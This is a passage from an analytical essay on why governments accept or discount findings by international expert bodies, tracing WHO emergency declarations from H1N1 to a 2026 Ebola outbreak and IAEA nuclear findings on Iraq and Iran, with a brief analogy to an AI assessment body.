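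Whether H1N1 was a false alarm depends on whether the alarm was about spread or severity. The definition concerns spread, and the virus did spread around the world. The critics were judging severity. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated the true number at around 284,000, roughly what seasonal influenza kills in a mild year. But the regulations do not require a disease to be unusually severe.

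WHO's next big mistake was to act too slowly. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails in which officials worried that declaring one in June could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking judged in 2015 that the delay was unjustified.

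The committee on Congo's next large Ebola outbreak declined to recommend a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting the virus had crossed into Uganda, so it was hard to deny that the disease could spread internationally. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said the members saw nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. They were apparently worried about closed borders and lost trade. Those worries were sensible, but they were about the effects of a declaration, and the committee was supposed to advise on whether there was an emergency. It recommended a declaration in July, after a case in the city of Goma.

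In *An Analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 committee statements on nine events, including some, such as the respiratory disease MERS, for which WHO never declared an emergency. They found that committees interpreted the criteria for declaring one vaguely and inconsistently, and often failed to explain which criteria an outbreak had met.

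The committee on COVID-19 met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split over whether to declare an emergency. There were fewer than 600 confirmed cases at the time, nearly all in China. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited another week to declare one. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which governments had asked for, concluded in *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021) that WHO could have declared the emergency on January 22.

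Most of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency in June 2022, and nine of its 15 members still opposed it in July. Tedros declared one anyway, arguing that the disease was spreading quickly in new ways that scientists understood too little. He was the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's support. The committee supported the 2024 declaration, which followed the spread of a new mpox strain from Congo to its neighbors.

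In 2026 Tedros declared an Ebola emergency without waiting for a committee. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola, on May 15, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, and Tedros made the declaration two days later. WHO's statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), goes through the criteria one at a time, much as Mullen and colleagues had wanted. It calls the event extraordinary partly because eight of the first 13 samples were positive and people were dying in clusters across Ituri province, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than had been detected. There was no approved vaccine or treatment. Two travelers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, which was evidence of international spread.

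The warning was right. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 12,550 confirmed cases in Congo by December 2, including 6,209 deaths, and transmission remained high.

The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it, but its agreement is weak evidence that the declaration was right. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* quotes the committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, telling reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision," although Blumberg also said the committee's task was to decide whether there was an emergency. A committee that sets out to support a decision resembles the followers of Goldman's guru, who believe whatever the guru says.

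### What governments did

The best count of governments' responses comes from the West African Ebola epidemic, when WHO recommended no general ban on travel or trade. Rhymer and Speare (2017), in *Countries' Response to WHO's Travel Recommendations During the 2013–2016 Ebola Outbreak*, found usable information on 187 countries. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-hit countries, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. In all, 31% went beyond WHO's advice.

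The other 69% may have followed the advice for reasons other than deference. Many of them had few visitors from Guinea, Liberia or Sierra Leone, so they gave up little by following it, and some may have reached the same view on their own.

In *Domestic Politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, Worsnop (2017) argued that governments use barriers as political cover, to show worried citizens that they are doing something. Data from the H1N1 pandemic supported this. Democracies with weak health systems were more likely than other countries to impose barriers, and did so sooner. Their leaders have the most to fear from the public if an outbreak goes badly.

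In January 2020 WHO again advised against travel restrictions. The United States announced a ban on most foreign travelers from China the next day, and by late April every destination in the world had travel restrictions, according to the UN's tourism agency. Yet governments were slow to take the measures WHO had recommended, such as preparing to find, test and isolate patients. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which many countries waited to see what would happen.

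WHO's 2026 declaration said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures come from fear and "have no basis in science." They also push travelers onto unmonitored routes, where nobody can screen them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a US order barring many foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan took effect the day after the declaration. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that Jordan and Bahrain followed with restrictions on May 19 and Canada on May 27.

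The United States later tightened its rules. On July 13 it put its own citizens in Congo on a "do-not-board" list until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country. The entry ban on travelers from Uganda and South Sudan applied even to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, according to the CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas*.

Such bans also affect countries that don't impose them. KLM stopped flying to Uganda's main airport, Entebbe, because other countries' rules restricted anyone who had recently passed through it, including the airline's crews. A government that followed WHO's advice could therefore still lose its flights because other governments had not.

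Uganda closed its border with Congo on May 27, against WHO's guidance, after Congolese patients had exposed Ugandan health workers to the virus (AP, *Uganda closes its border with Congo*, 2026). But by June it was protesting against other countries' bans on Ugandans. *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* (The Standard) quotes the complaint that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly." Tedros, visiting Kampala, agreed that the restrictions were unnecessary (allAfrica, *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*, 2026). In October, he advised Kenya against closing its borders after its first imported case (allAfrica, *WHO Urges Kenya to Avoid Border Closures, Prioritise Screening and Contact Tracing*, 2026).

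The European Union did not impose bans, even after the United States publicly urged European governments to do so in June. This was at least partly because the EU agreed with WHO, since its own health committee had judged the risk to Europeans to be low and a spokesperson said there was no evidence that more border measures were needed. Uganda's decision to postpone its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people, is a better example of possible deference. WHO had advised affected countries to consider postponing mass gatherings, and doing so was a sacrifice. But Uganda already had confirmed cases in its capital and might well have acted without the advice.

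### The 2024 amendments and the American departure

After COVID-19, governments renegotiated the regulations. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the changes, which took effect in September 2025. The most prominent is a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency." To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease that

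1. has spread widely to and within multiple states,
2. is exceeding the capacity of their health systems,
3. is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and
4. requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

A high risk of any of the first three is enough, so WHO doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up.

Other changes address older complaints. WHO must now tell governments who sat on the Emergency Committee and what evidence supports its recommendations. When a government refuses WHO's help in a serious outbreak, WHO "should" now share information with other states; the old text used "may." Governments also created a committee to oversee how countries carry out the regulations, but made it consultative and explicitly non-punitive. The United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance mechanism.

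The United States had started the renegotiation in 2022 by proposing a broad package of amendments. In July 2025, before the changes were due to take effect, a new US administration rejected them on the ground that they threatened American sovereignty. WHO answered that it has no power to order lockdowns or anything else, and the text affirms every state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. In all, eleven states rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. According to WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, the amended text is in force for 184 of 197 states.

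The United States also left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice. Its stated reasons were WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of member states and an unfair share of the costs. These complaints about WHO's record, procedure and funding are hard to separate. The departure cannot explain the American travel ban that followed in May, because Canada, Jordan and Bahrain, all still WHO members, imposed similar bans within days.

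### Secrecy, errors or the cost of obeying

Secrecy explains the criticism of WHO better than it explains what governments did. WHO published the names of its Ebola committee in 2014, and almost a third of countries still went beyond its advice. The comparison with 2009 is imperfect because Ebola frightens people more than influenza does. The timing in 2026 is stronger evidence. The American order took effect before the Emergency Committee had met, and WHO did not publish the committee's recommendations until May 22, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Governments that had already imposed restrictions could not have been reacting to how fairly the committee reached its advice.

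Procedural theory better explains the behavior of countries where outbreaks happen. These countries take part in the process through consultation and a seat on the committee, and in 2026 Congo and Uganda cooperated with a finding that was bound to hurt their trade. Tedros thanked both for their frankness. But they also had sick people and wanted help, and WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund by May 20. Uganda ignored the advice a week later, even though it had taken part in the process.

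The expertise theory predicts that governments with few specialists will defer most. Worsnop found nearly the opposite among democracies, where those with weak health systems tended to impose more barriers. Defenders of the theory could rightly answer that a weak health system also makes an imported case more dangerous. The United States is a harder case for both critics and defenders. It has one of the world's strongest public health agencies, so the theory predicts that it would trust its own judgment over WHO's. But the theory also predicts that it would dispute WHO's data, and the quarrel in 2026 was mostly about what to do at the border. With its ban, the United States treated the outbreak as more threatening than WHO did.

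WHO may also have overstated its expertise on travel restrictions. Grépin and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most based on models, and found that imposing restrictions early could slow the spread of the virus, although much of the evidence was weak. Ebola is different because people generally become infectious only once they have symptoms, so screening departing travelers should catch more infectious people. It is reasonable to believe that bans do more harm than good in an Ebola outbreak, but the claim that they have no basis in science is stronger, and governments have some reason to doubt it after COVID-19.

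WHO's errors seem to have influenced its own later decisions. The criticism over H1N1 may have contributed to its caution about Ebola in 2014, and the criticism over Ebola to its speed over Zika in 2016. An effect on governments is harder to find. The declarations are far too few to establish a track record by the standard worked out earlier, and people disagree about whether the most famous supposed false alarm was one. In early 2020 some governments may have remembered H1N1 and assumed that the new virus would also be mild. This would fit the track-record theory, but it is a guess about what officials were thinking.

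The 2026 outbreak fits that theory less well. The warning proved correct within weeks, and the United States responded by tightening its restrictions. The growing epidemic made WHO's finding more believable, but it also made the advice to keep borders open harder to follow. A body's good record of spotting danger does not necessarily make people trust its advice on how to respond, and may sometimes make them trust that advice less.

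The burden of complying explains the pattern best. A travel ban is quick and visible, and most of the burden falls on foreigners. Preparing hospitals and laboratories is slow and expensive, and voters may never notice. A government that cares mainly about its own burden will therefore ban travelers too readily and prepare too little, which is what happened in February 2020. This also explains how Uganda could close its own border and object when others closed theirs. The explanation is close to the simple hypothesis that states accept the findings that suit them. It does not explain why European governments resisted both American pressure and whatever pressure they faced at home in 2026, but secrecy and past errors explain even less of the pattern.

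### WHO's defense

WHO can argue that its critics blame it for limits that governments imposed. Governments wrote regulations without sanctions or inspections, and in 2024 they declined to add a real compliance mechanism. WHO also depends on affected countries to report outbreaks, so it has reason to avoid humiliating them. Travel bans punish countries that report, which might well make other governments hesitate before reporting the next outbreak. Congo's health minister called the 2026 bans "discriminatory" while admitting that the country's first response had been inadequate.

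Tedros has often pointed out that when WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, its highest level of alert, there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China. The Independent Panel partly supported this argument by blaming governments as well as WHO for the month lost in February 2020. Declaring the emergency a week earlier might have saved lives if governments had used the time, but their behavior in February suggests that many would not have.

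The defense is weaker for 2014 and 2019. Nobody forced WHO to wait more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, or forced its committee in 2019 to put the effects of an announcement ahead of the definition of an emergency. WHO has at least become faster. In 2026, the Director-General declared an emergency before convening a committee, which WHO (2026) attributed to "the need for urgent action." Declaring the emergency first gave up some of the independent checking that a committee is supposed to provide.

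### Whether the alarm should have more than two settings

Until 2025, WHO either declared an outbreak an international emergency or did not. A yes-or-no declaration can fail countries that should act at different levels of risk. Suppose outbreaks come in three equally common kinds, with a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of spreading widely, and WHO's experts can tell which is which. A neighboring country should take costly precautions when the chance is above 30%, and a distant country only when it is above 70%.

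If WHO sounds the alarm at 40% or more, the average chance behind an alarm is 60%. The neighbor then acts when it should, but the distant country never acts, even when the true chance is 80%. If WHO sounds the alarm only at 80%, the distant country acts when it should. But outbreaks without an alarm then have an average chance of 25%, so the neighbor ignores the 40% ones. No single threshold works for both countries, though publishing the percentages would.

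Having to either declare an emergency or not also raises the stakes of each decision. The 2019 committee might have found it easier to express serious concern if it had had an option in between. Stocking's panel had recommended an intermediate level for this kind of case in 2015. While negotiating the 2024 amendments, governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an emergency and instead added a level above the existing one. The new level would not have helped in 2014 or 2019, when the problem was reluctance to declare an ordinary emergency.

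WHO's earlier experience with a graded alarm shows that grades can mislead too. In 2009 it used a separate six-phase scale for influenza, which measured how widely a virus had spread. On June 11 it moved H1N1 to phase 6, the highest, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. Many people took this to mean that the disease was extremely severe, although WHO described its severity as moderate. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect automatically at phase 6, so the choice of phase had large financial consequences. A graded alarm needs a clear definition of what it measures, and people will lobby over its levels, just as they do over a simple alarm, if laws or contracts depend on them.

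The 2026 declaration came closer to what the reformers wanted. WHO announced an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, and rated the risk as high in the region and low globally. It gave different advice to affected countries, their neighbors and all other countries, and its *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) again tailored the recommendations to the risk facing each group of states. Distant governments could therefore see that WHO considered their risk low, but the United States, Canada, Jordan and Bahrain still imposed their bans.

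## Nuclear inspectors' findings on Iraq and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, can gather its own evidence because it has a legal right to inspect nuclear sites in most of the world, whereas WHO cannot send inspectors to an outbreak without the government's permission. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, and the United States invaded within two weeks. In June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

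### How the agency reaches a finding

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks on their nuclear material. Each country declares what uranium and plutonium it has and where, and updates that declaration as material moves. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

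At plants that process material in bulk, they also calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurements are imperfect, so the calculated amount missing is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 10 kg and the agency investigates whenever more than 16.5 kg seems to be missing, which limits false alarms to 5%. It would detect a theft of 33 kg 95% of the time. But the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it would detect a theft of 8 kg only about 20% of the time. Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness by showing whether anyone has moved material.

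Accounting reveals nothing about sites that a country hasn't declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities and found nothing wrong, while Iraq secretly ran a large program to enrich uranium (concentrate the isotope that bombs need). The agency then adopted tools for finding what countries conceal. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories test the particles for enriched uranium or plutonium. Analysts study satellite images and trade records. Member states also share intelligence, which is very important because the agency has no spies.

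### From a finding to a verdict

The agency's secretariat (its inspectors and other staff, led by a Director General) reports what it has found and what it could not establish. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, votes on whether these findings amount to "non-compliance" and whether to report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

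In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was separated. Samples from the plant at Yongbyon pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The declaration was false, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium.

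In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites, where American satellite images suggested that North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it was leaving the treaty. In April the Board voted that North Korea was in non-compliance, and in May the Security Council urged it to reconsider leaving. The agency had used chemical analysis to expose North Korea's lie within a year, but governments could not agree to do much about it.

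### What ElBaradei reported on Iraq

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441, which let them go anywhere without notice and interview scientists in private. On March 7, 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Council. By then, inspectors had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. They had sampled air, water and vegetation and driven a radiation detector about 2,000 kilometers in three weeks. The agency had also brought in specialists in making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

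Several governments had given the agency documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. The agency compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were fake. The evidence was clear. For example, one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday.

Iraq had also tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which most US intelligence agencies thought were for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for 81-millimeter rockets. The IAEA examined rocket designs, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, and found that these records were consistent with Iraq's account. It concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

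ElBaradei told the Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme." He added that the agency was still investigating some of Iraq's purchases and would keep monitoring the country.

### Why the United States and its allies discounted it

According to the UN Security Council's record, US Secretary of State Colin Powell replied at the same meeting that in 1991 the agency had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear program, and he warned that it was now reaching a similar conclusion. He also cited experts from a European country who thought that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than unguided rockets required. But his main argument was that the Council needed to know whether Iraq had decided to disarm. A country that had, he said, would volunteer everything, as South Africa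 did, and inspectors would not have to "look under every rock."

On this view the agency had answered the wrong question, which is the failure of salience that Cash and colleagues describe. The agency was also responsible only for nuclear inspections. A separate UN team under Hans Blix was looking for chemical and biological weapons and still had a long list of unanswered questions. A government could therefore have accepted all of ElBaradei's findings and still favored war.

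Vice President Dick Cheney said "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong" in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), broadcast nine days after the Council meeting. He argued that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing.

Track-record theory predicts this kind of argument, but Cheney applied it only to the inspectors. US intelligence had made the same mistake. In the interview, he recalled being told before the Gulf War that Iraq was eight to ten years from a nuclear weapon, when it was really within one or two. The failure gave reason to doubt everyone's estimates but didn't justify trusting the CIA over the inspectors. The inspectors had also since spent much of the 1990s in Iraq, dismantling the program they had missed.

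Cheney had a better case when he doubted that a failure to find something proves that it isn't there. By the same odds rule that applies to warnings, the value of a clean report depends on how often inspectors would miss a real program. Suppose an official is 80% sure that Iraq has a program (odds of 4 to 1) and assumes that inspectors will always clear a country that has none. If the official thinks inspectors would miss a real program 10% of the time, a clean report should lower the estimate to 29%. If they would miss it half the time, the estimate should fall only to 67%. If the official thinks Iraq can hide any program from inspectors, the estimate should stay at 80%.

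American analysts came close to that last position, according to the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed to find out what went wrong. They remembered being fooled before 1991 and often treated contrary evidence as more Iraqi deception. U.S. Army rocket analysts called Iraq's explanation of the tubes "a poorly disguised cover story." The commission concluded that some people had come to believe a theory that nothing could disprove.

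The analysts could have settled whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges without trusting the IAEA. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq had based its own, but the CIA declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also argued that the price, up to $17.50 a tube, was high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube for tubes made to looser tolerances.

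The Niger documents are an even clearer case. An Italian journalist gave them to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. State Department analysts soon warned that they might be fakes, but the CIA had still not checked them when Bush referred to Iraq's search for African uranium in the State of the Union address in January 2003. The IAEA recognized the forgery as soon as it had copies. The CIA agreed when it finally examined the documents, and in April, after the invasion, it withdrew the reports based on them.

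The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, found that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also never formally reassessed its judgments after the inspectors returned, although a decision about war rested on them. The inquiry concluded that the committee should have done so.

France, Russia and Germany praised the inspectors' work, but they already opposed the war, so the finding suited them. Mexico is a more interesting case because it depended heavily on trade with the United States, which wanted its vote on the Security Council. Its foreign minister complained about Iraq's grudging cooperation but still asked for more time for diplomacy. The United States and Britain eventually abandoned a second resolution without putting it to a vote. The inspectors' findings may have influenced Mexico, but Mexican voters also strongly opposed the war.

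### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had steadily lost the ability to restart it. It found no attempt to buy uranium abroad after 1991. It uncovered one offer of uranium, from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraq seems to have turned down because of the sanctions.

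The group judged that the tubes were for rockets but acknowledged that some facts did not fit well. Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets just before the war, so Powell had reason to ask why it wanted such precise ones. According to the WMD Commission, the group's explanation was mainly that engineers who feared a demanding boss had tightened the specifications because they had no time to work out why the rockets were inaccurate.

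The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended. This partly supports those who said Iraq's intentions were the real issue. But the United States claimed that Iraq had already restarted its nuclear program, and the inspectors were right that there was no sign of this.

### Iran from 2003 to the 2025 finding

On March 17, 2003, the day after Cheney said he was wrong, ElBaradei told the Board about a visit to a pilot centrifuge plant in Iran (ElBaradei, 2003, *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors (Excerpts)*). An exiled opposition group had exposed the site, at Natanz, the previous August. By November 2003 the secretariat had reported that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years and had repeatedly breached its safeguards agreement.

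The Board did not call this non-compliance until September 2005, after Iran resumed work it had agreed to suspend. The main facts had been available for almost two years, but the Board waited because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to give the talks a chance. The timing was plainly political. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

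The Board treated South Korea more leniently. In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance. There were good reasons for leniency, since South Korea had come forward and cooperated and the quantities were very small, but it was also an American ally.

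In November 2011 the secretariat published an annex on the possible military side of Iran's program. It drew on more than 1,000 pages of documents, information from more than ten countries, and the agency's own work. The annex described research relevant to a nuclear explosive, most of it done before the end of 2003, and the secretariat judged the information credible overall. Iran called the documents forgeries. In 2015, after Iran agreed with six powers to limit its program, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003 and found no credible signs of such work after 2009.

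The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits. By then the agency was investigating uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reports that questions about two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin, remained open in 2024.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
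| February 4, 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 5, 2024 | Censured Iran for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 12, 2025 | Found non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 20, 2025 | Demanded full compliance and information on uranium stocks | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 10, 2026 | Ordered Iran to declare its stocks and allow checks | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 9, 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

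China and Russia voted to report Iran in 2006 but opposed every resolution in the table from 2024 on, even though the technical picture had become more worrying. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above its 2006 level and close to the 90% typical of weapons. China and Russia could reasonably blame the United States for abandoning the deal, but who was responsible for the crisis is a separate question from whether the inspectors' measurements were correct.

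The June 2025 resolution followed a long secretariat report of May 31. The resolution found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. Iran called it political and announced that it would build another enrichment plant (Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025)).

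In the May report, the agency also stated that the undeclared activities belonged to a program that had ended in the early 2000s, and that it had no credible indication that Iran was running a similar one. This reassuring finding attracted less attention.

### The attacks and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on July 2. In September Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board's November resolution, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader and starting a war that was still going on that September.

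That month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. This made sanctions possible, but Russia and China were likely to block them (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026)). In October Director General Rafael Grossi told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

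By November inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report that put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg at the last count. The agency should check such material every month, but it had not seen any of it since the 2025 attacks. The stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kg as enough for one bomb. Grossi's figure of up to ten bombs comes from this calculation. He has stressed that it does not mean Iran has a weapon.

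The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on November 19 that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says it will resume full cooperation once the military threats end.

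### Iran's charge of bias and the agency's answer

Iran accuses the agency of relying on intelligence from its enemies, holding Iran to rules it does not apply to others, and giving Israel and the United States an excuse for war. In June 2025, days after the first attacks, Grossi said in an interview that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Iran's foreign ministry replied that it was too late to say so. On the wider charge, Grossi said that a decision to attack is political and has nothing to do with what the agency reports.

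Iran was wrong to suggest that Grossi had been hiding this, since the May report already contained much the same finding. The accusation about intelligence deserves more attention, and its seriousness depends on how the agency used the intelligence. The agency tested the Niger documents that governments gave it and exposed them as fake, although the finding embarrassed its most powerful member. Turquzabad shows a safer way to use intelligence. Israel's prime minister publicly named the place in 2018, inspectors took samples there in 2019, and laboratories found uranium particles, so the agency didn't have to take Israel's word for what was there.

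The 2011 annex is easier to attack because it relied much more on documents that outsiders could not check. Some of the countries that supplied the documents would not let the agency give Iran copies, so Iran had little chance to show that any were fake. Agreement among ten countries may also be weaker evidence than it seems if several got their information from the same source. The WMD Commission found that American officials had mistaken frequent reports from a single source on Iraq for confirmation.

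Even if the agency tests every tip perfectly, its findings can be lopsided. Suppose two countries are hiding something, but only one has enemies with good spies. The agency will receive tips about that country and probably find its secret, but miss the other's. Each finding is true, but the choice of whom to investigate reflects who has the best intelligence services. The findings are also lopsided because Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty and so does not have to accept the same inspections.

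### Whether being right about Iraq helped the agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency's reputation rose quickly among people with nothing to gain from its being wrong. The agency and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. The United States had opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave up after finding almost no support, and the agency's Board of Governors reappointed him that year.

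On Meet the Press in 2006, the interviewer asked Cheney why anyone should believe American intelligence about Iran after Iraq. Cheney replied that much of the information came from the IAEA, an international body "that I think most people wouldn't question." When the interviewer reminded him that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq, Cheney said he would have to go back and look. He was willing to use the agency's credibility without admitting how the agency had earned it. He expected the audience to trust the IAEA, which is some evidence that its record was useful.

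A better test came in 2017. Donald Trump's administration disliked the 2015 deal, but US law required it to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was complying. The IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's main limits, and the administration twice certified that Iran was complying. It refused to certify a third time, but its stated reason was that the deal did not serve American interests well enough. The administration thus accepted an unwelcome finding, but it may not have been deferring to the IAEA, because American intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion.

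In 2025 the agency's good record gave it little influence over the decision to go to war. When Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the first strikes, he said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, an estimate that depended on the agency's measurements. The agency's finding that it saw no current weapons program had less effect. That week Trump also dismissed his own intelligence director's testimony that Iran was not building a weapon.

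None of the three theories easily explains the pattern alone. Procedural theory would attribute the rejection to the agency's being foreign or unrepresentative, but American leaders also rejected similar assessments from their own agencies in 2003 and 2025. Expertise theory doesn't fit the dispute over the tubes well. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, largely agreed with the IAEA, yet the CIA gained confidence from army rocket specialists who had the right credentials but didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets and were wrong. The track-record theory explains why Cheney brought up 1991, but not why he forgot that his own side had made the same mistake. The suspicion that governments use the findings they like explains the pattern better than any of these theories, though 2017 is a partial exception.

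### What inspection rights add to reputation

A good reputation makes people more likely to believe inspectors' findings, but it does not give inspectors any more information. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not know where all of Iran's enriched uranium is, and even complete trust in its staff would not help them find it. Likewise, if an AI assessment body had never been inside a lab, being trusted would not help it learn what was there.

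Iraq shows the value of giving inspectors access. After inspectors left in 1998, American analysts had little reliable information, and they became more worried partly because no inspectors were there. When inspectors returned, they could visit factories, ask for purchase records, question engineers and check one answer against another. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, written by a former member of the IAEA's team, reports that American nuclear experts were among the UN inspectors. If the US government had wanted to use the inspectors' information, it would therefore not have had to rely only on an outside body's word.

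ElBaradei argued in February 2003 that intrusive inspections could show whether a country had a weapons program even if it did not fully cooperate (UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity*). He was proved right, but only because Iraq let inspectors in under the threat of invasion. Powell argued at the time, probably correctly, that the troops at Iraq's border had done more than any resolution to produce what cooperation there was. A legal right of access helps inspectors much less in a country that is prepared to defy it.

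A right to enter at least makes refusal a breach that others can act on, as the IAEA Board did with North Korea. Without that right, a country can turn inspectors away without explanation. Refusal is also evidence of guilt when an innocent country would have no reason to refuse. This inference was fairly strong for North Korea in 1993. It is weaker for Iran since June 2025, because a country with nothing to hide might also hesitate to show its nuclear sites to outsiders while other countries were bombing them.

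Lost access is also difficult to replace. Cameras and seals create a continuous record of where material has been, and after a gap of a year and a half, inspectors would have to rebuild much of that record by searching and measuring. If they then found less uranium than Iran had before the attacks, they might not be able to tell whether the rest was under rubble or in a secret plant.

### Findings and the use of force

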